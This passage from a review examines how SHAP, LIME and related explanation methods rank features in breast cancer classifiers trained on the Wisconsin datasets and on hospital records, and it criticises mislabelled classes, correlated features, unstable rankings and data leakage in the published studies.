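At adhesion grade 1, thicker clumps raise the score from 0.313 to 0.431, as expected from cytology. At adhesion grade 10, they lower it from 0.621 to 0.456. Nearly all of this reversal appears between grades 7 and 10, where the score rises by 0.25 for the thinnest clumps but only 0.035 for the thickest.

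Khater and colleagues took the high scores for thin clumps of "sticky cells" as a clue to how changes in tissue structure relate to cancer. Their reading of the scale is doubtful, because higher grades mean a closer resemblance to cancer and cancer cells tend to stick together less. A score of 10 therefore more probably indicates loose cells than sticky ones.

The researchers don't say how many real samples lie in that corner, but their printed numbers allow a rough estimate. Every average in the grid is consistent with a five-neighbour classifier applied to 140 samples, a fifth of the dataset. The adhesion grades along the edge of the full grid (1, 2, 3, 4.11, 7 and 10) are consistent with ten evenly spaced percentiles of those samples, with repeats removed. If this reading is right, 7 is the 89th percentile, and at most 15 of the 140 samples had an adhesion grade above 7. Adhesion and clump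 thickness have a correlation of 0.49, so those samples also tend to have thicker clumps, and probably a handful at most have very thin ones.

A nearest-neighbours classifier always uses five neighbours, even when the closest real samples look quite different from the one being classified. To calculate the score for the corner of the plot, the software gave every sample an adhesion grade of 10 and a clump thickness of 1, including the many benign samples whose other grades were low. The score of 0.621 may therefore come from a few distant malignant samples that were repeatedly counted as neighbours. Khater and colleagues acknowledge that partial dependence plots assume no correlation with the other features, but marginal adhesion has a correlation of 0.71 with uniformity of cell size. The dataset is public, so anyone could count the real cases in that corner, but until someone does, the score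 provides little evidence about tissue.

### First results on WDBC

For WDBC, Khater and colleagues kept only the ten "worst" features, partly because these had the strongest links to malignancy. Their neural network classified 98.6% of test samples correctly. SHAP ranked worst area first, followed by worst radius, worst concave points, worst perimeter and worst texture. A larger worst area raised the malignancy score. SHAP could not rank mean area because it was not an input to the network.

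The researchers suggested that abnormal cell growth might connect bare nuclei in WBC with worst area in WDBC, and said this needed more investigation. Their explanations cannot test the idea because neither dataset contains both features and each classifier learned from only one dataset.

A year earlier, Sathyan and colleagues had trained a neural network on all 30 WDBC features, and it classified 97% of test samples correctly. Worst radius, worst concave points and worst texture were among the leading features in their SHAP plot for the benign class. Khater and colleagues found the same pattern with the direction reversed.

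Sathyan and colleagues applied LIME to only two samples. Worst texture had the largest weight for the malignant sample, while low values of worst radius, mean concavity and worst perimeter tied for the largest weight for the benign one, at 0.1 each. They also plotted SHAP values against feature values and found roughly straight lines for mean texture and mean concave points. Each extra unit of either feature changed the network's score by about the same amount, with no apparent threshold.

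### Newer classifiers, same samples

Later researchers have mostly tried more elaborate classifiers on the same 569 samples. Raha, Dihan and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Predictive Analytics of Breast Cancer Using Ensemble Learning Techniques*, explained a random forest, as did *Advanced deep learning and transfer learning approaches for breast cancer classification* (2025). Alzahrani, Raza and Asghar (2025), in *Demystifying diagnosis*, combined two types of neural network. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A robust stacked neural network approach for early and accurate breast cancer*, fed the outputs of six classifiers into a neural network. Chhetri and Kumar (2025), in *Bridging Accuracy and Interpretability*, used a plain neural network. The most recent studies, by Bamodu and colleagues and in *Comparative Explainable AI for Breast Cancer Classification* (2026), compare explanations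 across several classifiers.

| Year | Study | Data and classifier | Method | Leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Sathyan and colleagues | WDBC, neural network | SHAP | Worst radius, worst concave points, worst texture |
| 2023 | Khater and colleagues | WBC, k-nearest neighbours | Permutation importance and SHAP | Bare nuclei, clump thickness |
| 2023 | Khater and colleagues | WDBC ("worst" features only), neural network | SHAP | Worst area, worst radius, worst concave points |
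| 2024 | Raha and colleagues | WDBC, random forest | SHAP | Worst perimeter, worst area, worst concave points |
| 2025 | Alzahrani and colleagues | WDBC, hybrid neural network | SHAP | Worst perimeter |
| 2025 | *Advanced deep learning and transfer learning approaches for breast cancer classification* | WDBC, random forest | SHAP | Mean radius, mean perimeter, mean area |
| 2025 | Li and colleagues | WDBC, average over six classifiers | SHAP | Worst concave points, worst radius, worst texture |
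| 2025 | Chhetri and Kumar | WDBC, neural network | SHAP | Mean concave points, mean concavity, worst concave points |
| 2026 | *Comparative Explainable AI for Breast Cancer Classification* | WDBC, gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression | SHAP | Seven of the top ten shared by both |
| 2026 | Bamodu and colleagues | WDBC, tree ensembles | SHAP | Worst perimeter, worst concave points, worst area |

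A measure of size comes first in most of the WDBC rankings. It hardly matters whether that measure is radius, perimeter or area, because the three are nearly the same measurement. For example, the average worst radius of the benign samples is 13.4 pixels. A circle of that radius has a perimeter of 84 and an area of 562, and Bamodu and colleagues report benign averages of 87 and 559. SHAP divides the credit for size among these features, so small differences between classifiers can change which one comes first.

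Concave points ranks first in two of the 2025 studies. Chhetri and Kumar found a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.469 for mean concave points, 1.018 for mean concavity and 0.990 for worst concave points. Worst area ranked seventh, at 0.659. These values are on the scale of the network's raw output, which goes well above 1, so they are not differences in probability. In the one malignant sample Chhetri and Kumar explained with LIME, mean concavity ranked first. They also trained a single decision tree, which relied most on worst perimeter.

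Li and colleagues calculated SHAP values for each of their six classifiers and averaged them. They present the average as an explanation of the whole system, but they did not explain the neural network that combines the six outputs into a final decision. Because Shapley values add up across models, the average describes a simpler system that weights all six classifiers equally, while the neural network may weight them quite differently.

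They also reverse the class sizes of WDBC, giving 212 benign and 357 malignant samples. If their code has the same error, the ranking still holds, because it ignores the direction of each effect. But dots that seem to indicate cancer would indicate a benign diagnosis, and the perfect recall they report would be for benign samples.

For one patient that Alzahrani and colleagues show in detail, a worst perimeter of 119.4, a worst smoothness of 0.155 and a worst area of 915.3 pushed the prediction towards cancer, while a mean perimeter of 107.1 pushed it away. The two perimeter features are closely related, and a network can give one a negative effect to offset part of the other, so this result does not show that a long average perimeter protects against cancer. Mean perimeter is also missing from the list of 18 features on which the researchers say they trained the network.

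They also treat the base value of −0.1734 as the cut-off between cancer and no cancer. The base value is only an average, so a patient can score above it and still be on the benign side of the actual cut-off. Another illustration gives SHAP values for tumour size and lymph node involvement, which are not recorded in WDBC.

*Advanced deep learning and transfer learning approaches for breast cancer classification* is also hard to compare with the rest, in this case because it apparently used an altered copy of the WDBC file. The study filled in missing values and deleted 15 duplicates, but the standard file has no missing values.

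In a LIME example from Raha and colleagues, one sample's worst area and worst radius were below average, which counted towards a benign diagnosis. Its worst concave points and worst concavity were far above average, at 2.05 and 2.59 on what appears to be a scale of standard deviations. The random forest gave a 64% probability of cancer. For this sample, the dents in the nuclei outweighed their size, even though worst perimeter and worst area ranked highest over all samples.

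### Nuclei mistaken for tumours

All 30 features in WDBC describe cell nuclei, which are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across. Raha and colleagues mistakenly explain worst perimeter as the length of the tumour's boundary and worst radius as the distance from the tumour's centre to its edge. Li and colleagues make the same mistake, describing worst radius as the maximum size of the tumour.

The error matters because doctors also look at the size and outline of the whole tumour. An irregular edge on a mammogram may worry a radiologist, and tumour size helps to determine the stage of a cancer. Nuclei can be large and dented in a small tumour, or small and round in a large benign lump. A doctor who took "worst radius" to mean tumour size would therefore try to confirm it by measuring the tumour instead of examining the nuclei.

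Feature names can also mislead. Smoothness and symmetry have higher values in the dataset's malignant samples: in the figures from Bamodu and colleagues, worst smoothness averages 0.145 in malignant samples and 0.125 in benign ones, and worst symmetry averages 0.323 and 0.270. Raha and colleagues write that both tend to be lower in malignant cells, which is true in the everyday sense of the words but not of the dataset's values. Someone who relied on the names could conclude that a correct SHAP plot was reversed.

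### How the features compare with what pathologists look for

Raha and colleagues note that malignant nuclei are typically larger, more irregular and less symmetrical than benign ones, and vary more in size and shape. Pathologists also look for coarse or uneven chromatin, the material in the nucleus that contains DNA. The WDBC dataset has a corresponding feature for each of these signs.

The table below uses the averages and test statistics that Bamodu and colleagues published for the whole dataset. Their Mann–Whitney statistic counts the pairs of one malignant and one benign sample in which the malignant sample has the higher value. Dividing it by the number of possible pairs, 212 × 357 = 75,684, gives the AUC that the feature would reach alone, without a classifier.

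| Feature | Benign average | Malignant average | AUC of the feature alone | Sign under the microscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter | 87.0 | 141.4 | 0.975 | Large nuclei |
| Worst area | 559 | 1,422 | 0.970 | Large nuclei |
| Worst concave points | 0.074 | 0.182 | 0.967 | Irregular, dented outlines |
| Worst concavity | 0.166 | 0.451 | 0.921 | Irregular, dented outlines |
| Worst texture | 23.5 | 29.3 | 0.785 | Uneven chromatin |
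| Worst symmetry | 0.270 | 0.323 | 0.737 | Lopsided nuclei |

The features that SHAP most often ranks first are also the ones that individually best separate benign from malignant tumours, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have identified the same features.

Several studies place texture among the leading features, although it separates the groups much less well than worst concavity does. This is probably because texture adds information that size and outline do not provide. SHAP can show this kind of contribution, which a feature-by-feature comparison misses. The Wisconsin group had already found texture useful in 1993, when the three features in its linear classifier were worst area, worst smoothness and mean texture.

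The prominence of the "worst" values also fits medical practice, where a few very abnormal nuclei can raise suspicion even when most of the sample looks ordinary.

### Why the match is weak evidence of discovery

Several of the researchers treat the agreement with pathology as support for their explanations, and some go further. Chhetri and Kumar write that the importance of concave points could help improve diagnosis and treatment, and Khater and colleagues hope their results will point towards the biological causes of the disease.

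The tools' agreement on WDBC is not strong evidence, because they had little chance to disagree. Sathyan and colleagues note that the dataset's features are defined so that higher values indicate malignancy. Bamodu and colleagues tested the 15 features that SHAP ranked highest and found that all of them had clearly higher averages in malignant samples. If SHAP had ranked any of the other 14 first, a researcher could still have written that the result agreed with pathology.

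The problem is greater in WBC, where the features are a physician's judgements. A high SHAP value for bare nuclei shows that the classifier relied heavily on the physician's judgement of bare nuclei, but it cannot show that the physician was looking at the right thing.

The match is still a useful check on the classifier. If SHAP had ranked the patient's identification number first, or a measurement with no known link to cancer, the researchers would have had good reason to look for a fault in the data. Because SHAP ranked nuclear size and dented outlines highest, some faults of that kind are less likely.

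Chhetri and Kumar report one result that pathologists did not expect, which is where a discovery would have to start. In their network, low values of mean fractal dimension raised the malignancy score, although Raha and colleagues expect malignant nuclei to have more intricate outlines and so higher values. Chhetri and Kumar mention the effect but do not pursue it. It could reflect a real property of malignant nuclei, or the network could be using fractal dimension to correct for something that its other inputs overstate. Retraining the network several times would show whether the effect is stable, and measuring nuclei from another hospital would show whether it occurs outside Wolberg's slides.

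## Do different models and methods flag the same features?

Classifiers trained on WDBC tend to flag the same two signs, large nuclei and dented outlines, but they often rank different measurements as most important. The ranking can change with the type of model, the explanation method or even the random seed used in training. Much of this variation arises because many of the features measure nearly the same thing.

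### Two comparisons from 2026

*Comparative Explainable AI for Breast Cancer Classification*, by Khalid Alalawi, compared SHAP rankings from logistic regression and XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. Bamodu and colleagues compared XGBoost with a random forest and with LightGBM, another boosting program. Both studies trained on 455 samples and tested on 114. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

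The table gives the SHAP rank of eight features in each model. Area error is the dataset's standard error for nuclear area.

| Feature | XGBoost (Taibah) | Logistic regression (Taibah) | XGBoost (Bamodu) | Random forest (Bamodu) | LightGBM (Bamodu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter | 8 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst concave points | 3 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst area | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Worst texture | 5 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
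| Area error | 2 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Mean concave points | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Worst radius | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Worst concavity | 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

In the Taibah study, the correlation between the two models over all 30 features was 0.578. Seven features appeared in both top tens, whereas two random lists would share about three, so the rankings are clearly related. But the models ranked some features very differently, such as radius error, which was third for logistic regression and 16th for XGBoost.

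In the published ranks, the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression is about −0.02 across XGBoost's top ten features, which casts doubt on Alalawi's claim that agreement is strongest among the higher-ranked features. Looking at only ten features tends to lower a correlation, but a value this close to zero means that the models hardly agreed on the order of these features, although they roughly agreed on which ones belong near the top.

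Bamodu and colleagues report higher figures: 0.86 between XGBoost and LightGBM, 0.82 between XGBoost and the random forest, and 0.67 between the random forest and LightGBM. These are not comparable with 0.578 because they cover only the 15 features that XGBoost ranked highest, and because all three models are built from decision trees. The calculation also seems to have used each feature's rank among all 30. Ranking the 15 features among themselves, as the method requires, gives about 0.90, 0.83 and 0.78.

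The two XGBoost models are more informative to compare because they were trained on the same dataset. The top eight features in Bamodu and colleagues' model are all in the Taibah model's top ten, but worst perimeter drops from first to eighth in the Taibah model, and worst concavity rises from eighth to first. The Taibah model had 100 trees, each up to three questions deep, while the other had 200, each up to five deep and trained on only 80% of the samples and features. The studies may also have held out different patients.

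### A trap in the performance tables

The two studies' recall figures for XGBoost do not appear to be comparable as measures of how many cancers each model found. The Taibah study's recall of 0.905 is for malignant samples (38 of 42), while the 0.986 in Bamodu and colleagues' paper, as noted earlier, appears to be for benign ones.

The rest of Bamodu and colleagues' table supports this reading. Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that are correct, so the underlying counts can be worked out from precision and recall. For all eight classifiers, these counts come out as whole numbers if "positive" means benign. Four of the classifiers are shown here.

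| Classifier | Published recall | Published precision | Cancers called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.986 (71/72) | 0.986 (71/72) | 1 |
| Random forest | 0.972 (70/72) | 0.959 (70/73) | 3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.000 (72/72) | 0.960 (72/75) | 3 |
| XGBoost | 0.986 (71/72) | 0.947 (71/75) | 4 |

The nearest-neighbour model's published precision of 0.960 is further evidence, because if its perfect recall referred to the 42 cancers, three false positives would give a precision of 42/45, or 0.933. According to a figure caption, the four tree ensembles missed one or two malignancies each, but those numbers match the counts of benign samples that the models called malignant. The ensembles seem to have missed three or four cancers each.

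On this reading, the two XGBoost models each found 38 of 42 cancers, so the apparent improvement disappears. The likely cause is that scikit-learn, a popular Python library, codes benign as 1 and malignant as 0 in its copy of WDBC. This coding would reverse the sign of the SHAP values but not affect the rankings above, which ignore sign.

### Why correlated features change the ranking

The radius and perimeter of a nucleus are almost the same measurement. Suppose both are 1.5 standard deviations above average for one patient, so $r=p=1.5$ on a standardised scale. A linear model could use either feature or both and make the same prediction.

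| Model | Prediction | SHAP value for radius | SHAP value for perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2r$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| $2p$ | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| $r+p$ | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The SHAP values follow from the LinearExplainer formula given earlier. All three explanations describe their models correctly. But radius and perimeter rise and fall together in real nuclei, so the three models would make almost the same predictions for every patient, and their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Small details of the data or the training settings determine which of the three models results.

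The values in the table are marginal SHAP values, which ignore correlations. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that this can give very wrong explanations, and they developed ways to estimate conditional values instead. In the example, suppose that radius and perimeter have a correlation of 0.99 and follow a normal distribution. Someone who knows only that the perimeter is 1.5 would expect a radius of $0.99\times1.5=1.485$, so the model $2r$ would be expected to return 2.97. Perimeter adds 2.97 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after radius:

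$$\phi_p=\tfrac12(2.97-0)+\tfrac12(3.0-3.0)=1.485$$

$$\phi_r=\tfrac12(3.0-0)+\tfrac12(3.0-2.97)=1.515$$

For the model $2p$, the two numbers swap, and for $r+p$ both are 1.5. The three explanations now nearly agree. The drawback is that perimeter gets almost half the credit in a model that never uses it. The order still depends on the model, with radius slightly ahead in one and perimeter in another.

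Aas and colleagues tested their estimates on simulated data, where they could calculate the true conditional values. In a test with ten features and skewed data, the ordinary KernelExplainer method had an average error of 1.182, and their best method reduced it to 0.199. TreeExplainer had almost the same error as KernelExplainer, 1.181, in the setting meant to allow for some correlation. The comparison favours conditional methods, since marginal values are not meant to estimate the true conditional values, but it shows that TreeExplainer is a poor substitute for a proper conditional estimate.

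### What happens when researchers retrain the same model

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 XGBoost models on WDBC, changing only the random seed, and ranked each model's features by mean absolute SHAP value. The table shows how often two features swapped order between models. If the order were random, the rate would be 50%.

| Pair of features | Correlation | Order changed |
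|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

The order of two features becomes unstable when they are correlated and about equally important to the model. The last pair shows that correlation alone is not enough. Of the 435 possible pairs, 162 changed order more than 10% of the time. Two other boosting programs gave similar results, but neural networks had 380 unstable pairs.

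KernelExplainer's sampling error could have caused some of the changes in the neural networks' feature rankings. To check, Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times with different background samples. Only 47 feature pairs were unstable, and worst perimeter and worst area never swapped order, so most of the variation came from training.

Repeating a run with a new seed does not always test whether a feature ranking is stable. When the researchers switched off XGBoost's random sampling of patients and features, all 50 models gave identical rankings. The rankings varied again when the models were trained on different 80% samples of the patients. A study could therefore report a ranking that is identical across seeds but would have been different with a slightly different set of patients.

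Caraker and colleagues also proved that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning free of ties. If one model relies more on radius and an equally good model relies more on perimeter, a ranking that stays the same for both must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied. The proof extends to conditional SHAP when the two features have equal effects.

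One remedy is to average the SHAP values of many retrained models. On WDBC, the order of worst perimeter and worst area changed 45% of the time for single models, 45% for averages of ten models and 30% for averages of 25. The published rate for averages of 50 is zero, but the researchers had only 50 models. If they drew every average from that set, only one average of 50 was possible, so the order could not change. The 30% rate for averages of 25 is a better guide, and it is far above the paper's general rule of less than 1% for ensembles of that size.

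### Grouping features that belong together

A simpler remedy is to stop ranking near-duplicates against each other. Aas and colleagues group correlated features and add up each group's SHAP values for each patient. In the radius and perimeter example, the pair's total is 3.0 in all three models.

Grouping helps less if the SHAP values ignore correlation. When Aas and colleagues explained a model of mortgage defaults, one group of features raised a customer's predicted risk the most under their conditional method but lowered it the most under ordinary KernelExplainer. Nobody knows the true values for real data like these, so the example shows a large disagreement but doesn't prove which method was right.

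The published averages allow a rough test of grouping on the two XGBoost models. The mean absolute SHAP values of worst radius, perimeter and area add up to about 1.40 for the Taibah model and 2.15 for Bamodu and colleagues' model. The total for worst concavity and the worst and mean values of concave points is 2.19 in the first and 1.74 in the second. These sums are too high wherever two features move a patient's score in opposite directions, and a proper calculation would need each patient's values. Taken at face value, grouping removes the need to rank radius, perimeter and area against each other, but the models still disagree, with shape ranking first in the Taibah model and size in the other. Size and shape are also correlated in WDBC, so where to divide the groups is a matter of judgement.

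### When explanation methods disagree about one model

Feature rankings can differ even within a single trained model, depending on how importance is measured. XGBoost has its own importance measure, gain, which records how much a feature improves the trees' splits. In the Taibah study, worst perimeter ranked first by gain and eighth by SHAP in the same model.

Alalawi suggests that gain favours features with large numerical ranges, such as perimeter and area. This is unlikely, because a decision tree uses only the order of a feature's values, and the study had standardised the features anyway. A more plausible explanation is that a few early splits on worst perimeter separate most of the patients. SHAP, by contrast, divides the credit for nuclear size among all the features that help to measure it.

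Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this kind of conflict in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's attributions are on different scales.

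The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also hold the same position. Bamodu and colleagues' XGBoost model and random forest have the same top three features, but none in the same position, so feature agreement is 100% and rank agreement is zero. The choice of which measure to report can therefore make a paper's explanations look consistent or inconsistent.

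Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on non-medical data: two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. For the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. LIME and KernelExplainer agreed much more on the photographs, where they shared 95% of their top superpixels. Disagreement is common, but its extent seems to depend heavily on the data and on what counts as a feature.

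There was also no accepted way to resolve such disagreements. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Breast cancer studies have rarely compared SHAP and LIME in a way that could show whether they flag the same features. Sathyan and colleagues, for instance, applied LIME to only two WDBC samples. Alelyani, Alshammari and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Quantifying Breast Cancer Factors*, asked whether the two methods gave similar results for six models of Saudi patient data, but ran LIME on a single randomly chosen case. If LIME's list for one patient differs from a SHAP ranking over many patients, the patient may just be unusual. A fair test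 would compare both methods on the same model, patient by patient, for many patients.

Studies of other diseases suggest that such a test could find large differences. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, used blood tests from 615 people. SHAP rankings from three tree-based models correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, but the top-five lists from SHAP and LIME shared between one and four features. Close agreement between models under one method is therefore weak evidence that another method would agree. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026), the highest correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11.

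SHAP and LIME can give conflicting results without either being wrong. As Aas and colleagues point out, SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average over all cases, while LIME explains how it differs from the average over similar cases. Nuclear size can therefore matter a great deal in a SHAP explanation and very little in a LIME one.

### LIME can change between runs

LIME can also flag different features when it is rerun on the same sample, because it generates its altered copies at random. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one WDBC sample, with the same random forest and 1,000 new copies each time. Every run listed five features, but only three appeared in all 100 lists.

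Over 20 runs, the same two features always took the first two places, though not always in the same order. The published agreement score for first place, 0.61, fits one feature leading in 15 runs and the other in five. A doctor who saw only one run could not tell that the top feature might have been different in another.

In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) found the same problem in WBC. They ran LIME ten times on one sample, using 5,000 copies per run, and compared the resulting feature lists in pairs. With a random forest, on average 9% of the features in a pair of lists appeared in only one of them. The average rose to 58% with a neural network, a large share for a dataset with only nine cell features.

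These figures come from single samples, and LIME can be much more repeatable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.944 between two LIME runs. Even so, rerunning LIME changed the ranking more than replacing exact ages with broad age bands did. SHAP is usually more repeatable than LIME. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026), SHAP led to the same conclusion every time for all 50 cases from a diabetes dataset, while LIME did so for only five.

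Researchers have developed several variants of LIME to make it more stable. Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME runs a statistical test each time it chooses a feature. If the best candidate's lead over the runner-up is small enough to be due to chance, it generates more copies and starts again, up to a limit of 10,000 copies in their WDBC experiment. With S-LIME, the first four positions were the same in all 20 runs. The fifth still varied, because mean radius and worst concave points had almost equal effects on the prediction.

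Zafar and Khan's DLIME removes the randomness altogether, so repeated runs always give the same explanation. It sorts the training data into clusters, finds the cluster that best matches the patient and fits a linear formula to the real cases in it. However, their WBC experiment had only two clusters, so the formula described a large part of the dataset and was hardly local. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that a small dataset could make the explanations less accurate.

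The kernel width also affects stability. For on-or-off features such as superpixels, a theorem in *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of perturbed copies that is enough to bring LIME's weights close to their final values. That number contains the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, so halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. LIME may need far fewer copies in practice, because the theorem doesn't give a minimum. It still suggests that the most local explanations, which use the narrowest kernels, are the hardest to reproduce.

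### Does agreement between models make a feature robust?

Both 2026 WDBC studies treat agreement as a sign of robustness. The Taibah study calls its seven shared features "robust candidate predictive features". Bamodu and colleagues argue that features which rank highly in several kinds of model are more likely to reflect real biology and are therefore better suited to clinical decision rules.

The two tests give conflicting results on the same dataset, so which features count as robust depends on which models the researcher compares. Worst perimeter is in the top two in all three of Bamodu and colleagues' models, but it is not one of the seven Taibah features because logistic regression ranked it 11th. Worst texture is one of the seven, yet Bamodu and colleagues identify it as dependent on the model.

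Agreement between models is some evidence that a feature matters. Logistic regression and boosted trees work very differently, so if both rank a feature highly, its rank is unlikely to come from a quirk of one algorithm. But the models learned from the same patients and would share any fault in the data. If the operator in Wisconsin had drawn slightly larger outlines around nuclei that looked malignant, every classifier would have learned to rely on size, and their agreement would not have revealed the error.

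Researchers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to do this for neural networks, with an adjustable amount of agreement. Two methods may agree about such a network because of how it was trained, so their agreement is not evidence that either has identified the right features.

The exact order of the leading WDBC features is not stable under the stricter test of Caraker and colleagues' retraining experiment. Worst perimeter and worst area took the top places in two of Bamodu and colleagues' three models, but which of the two ranks higher is close to random. The broader finding that classifiers rely on nuclear size and dented outlines is much better supported, since features of both kinds appear near the top in all five models from the two 2026 studies.

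A low rank is also weak evidence that a feature is unimportant. Worst perimeter was the best single separator among the features compared earlier, but it ranked 11th for logistic regression, probably because radius and area carry most of the same information.

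## Which features do they flag in patient records, blood tests and radiologists' descriptions?

In patient records, SHAP and LIME flag age, breast density, tumour size and affected lymph nodes. In blood tests they flag glucose and resistin, a protein linked to inflammation, and in radiologists' descriptions they flag irregular shapes and spiky edges. Shape and edges are the most useful, because a radiologist can see them on a scan before diagnosis. Several of the other rankings come from classifiers that are often wrong, from data on only about a hundred people, or from information doctors get only after finding cancer.

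### Hospital records from Saudi Arabia

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Quantifying Breast Cancer Factors*, the Saudi study that ran LIME on a single patient, used 4,206 cases from a hospital in Dammam. The records covered age, breast density, family history, the patient's main complaint, hormone replacement therapy (HRT) and the ages at first period and first birth. The best of six classifiers, a random forest, was right 72% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that about 48% of the cases were malignant, so labelling every case benign would have been right about 52% of the time.

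| Classifier | Accuracy | LIME's top three features for the same patient |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 72% | Biopsy, family history, HRT |
| Logistic regression | 67% | Density, biopsy, HRT |
| Decision tree | 65% | Biopsy, family history, age |
| Neural network | 63% | Biopsy, HRT, density |
| Naive Bayes | 60% | HRT, biopsy, family history |
| Support vector machine | 59% | Density, age, HRT |

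Alelyani and colleagues report density, age and family history as the three leading factors. This ranking comes from applying SHAP to the logistic regression, which got a third of cases wrong, rather than to the more accurate random forest. LIME ranked "biopsy" first for three of the classifiers, but the study's table of features does not include it. If this feature records whether a doctor ordered a biopsy, the classifiers were partly relying on a doctor's existing suspicion.

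It is also unclear what the classifiers predicted. The paper describes a benign or malignant diagnosis but names the target as BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary and scale that radiologists use for breast findings. If the target was BI-RADS, the classifiers may have learned what a radiologist concluded from a scan, which can differ from what a pathologist finds in the tissue. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2023) are clearer in *Application of SHAP for Explainable Machine Learning*, where they used questionnaire answers to predict a positive mammogram, not cancer.

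In LIME's explanation of the random forest, having no family history and having the least dense type of breast both pushed this patient's score towards cancer, the opposite of what doctors would expect. A ranking by size alone would not show this, and the ranking here seems plausible because density, age and family history are all established risk factors. This patient may not be typical, or women with a family history may attend more check-ups while healthy, which would make them more likely to have a benign result in hospital data.

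The coding of breast density may also have caused problems. The scale runs from 1 for fatty breasts to 4 for extremely dense ones, but 5 means "unknown or different measurement system". If the researchers entered these codes into the logistic regression as plain numbers, the model treated unknown density as the highest density.

SHAP can describe how an inaccurate classifier makes its predictions, but the description is less useful for learning about cancer because it explains wrong predictions in the same way as right ones. A weak classifier's scores also tend to stay near the average, which leaves less to explain. The logistic regression gave the LIME patient a 56% chance of malignancy. If its average score was close to the 48% share of malignant cases, SHAP would have had only about eight percentage points to divide among all the features.

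A more elaborate classifier might not do much better with these records. Age, density and family history affect a woman's chance of developing cancer over many years, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular lump is malignant. Poor classification can also affect explanations of images. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) reports it as a suspected cause of its unusable SHAP results.

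### When the record gives away the answer

Arravalli, Chadaga and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of breast cancer using machine learning and explainable artificial intelligence*, used the records of 213 patients at a teaching hospital in Calabar, Nigeria. Their three best classifiers were 89% accurate, but they explained a different one, which combined the outputs of eight others and was 84% accurate. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 64 patients, with seven errors for each of the best classifiers and ten for the combined one. With so few patients, the true accuracy of a classifier that scored 89% could plausibly be between about 79% and 95%.

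The researchers used SHAP, LIME and three other tools. Anchor searches for if-then rules under which the classifier nearly always gives the same answer. ELI5 lists how much each feature contributes. QLattice builds its own model by searching for a short formula that predicts the diagnosis. All five tools flagged tumour size, affected lymph nodes and age, although the order varied. SHAP and LIME also flagged metastasis, the spread of cancer to other organs.

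The agreement looks impressive until one checks when doctors learn each of these facts.

| Feature | What the dataset records | When a doctor would usually know it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, menopause, history | The patient's details | At the first visit |
| Breast and quadrant | Where the tumour is | At the first examination or scan |
| Tumour size | Size of the removed tumour | After surgery |
| Involved nodes | Lymph nodes in the armpit that the tumour has reached | After tests on the nodes, usually once cancer is suspected or confirmed |
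| Metastasis | Whether the cancer has spread to other organs | After a cancer diagnosis |

In this problem, called leakage, the classifier learns from information that nobody would have when its prediction is needed. Benign tumours do not spread to lymph nodes or other organs, so a record of such spread already amounts to a cancer diagnosis. Tumour size is a less clear case, because surgeons remove benign tumours too and an ultrasound scan can estimate the size beforehand, but the dataset contains the measurement from after the operation.

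Leakage can make a classifier dangerous as well as less useful. Before a biopsy, nobody has counted the affected nodes, so the form might show zero. One published Anchor rule predicts a benign tumour when no nodes are affected and the tumour measures up to about 4 cm. The rule covers 55% of cases and matches the classifier's answer 87% of the time. A woman with a 3 cm cancer would satisfy it if her untested nodes were recorded as zero. Yet Arravalli and colleagues suggest using SHAP and LIME in initial screening, and SHAP to guide decisions about biopsies.

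More explanation tools do not solve the problem of leakage. The researchers also checked their results with statistical tests and with mutual information, which measures how closely a feature is linked to the diagnosis. Leakage strengthens that link, so the features that should raise suspicion score well on these checks. Finding the leakage requires knowing when each value entered the record.

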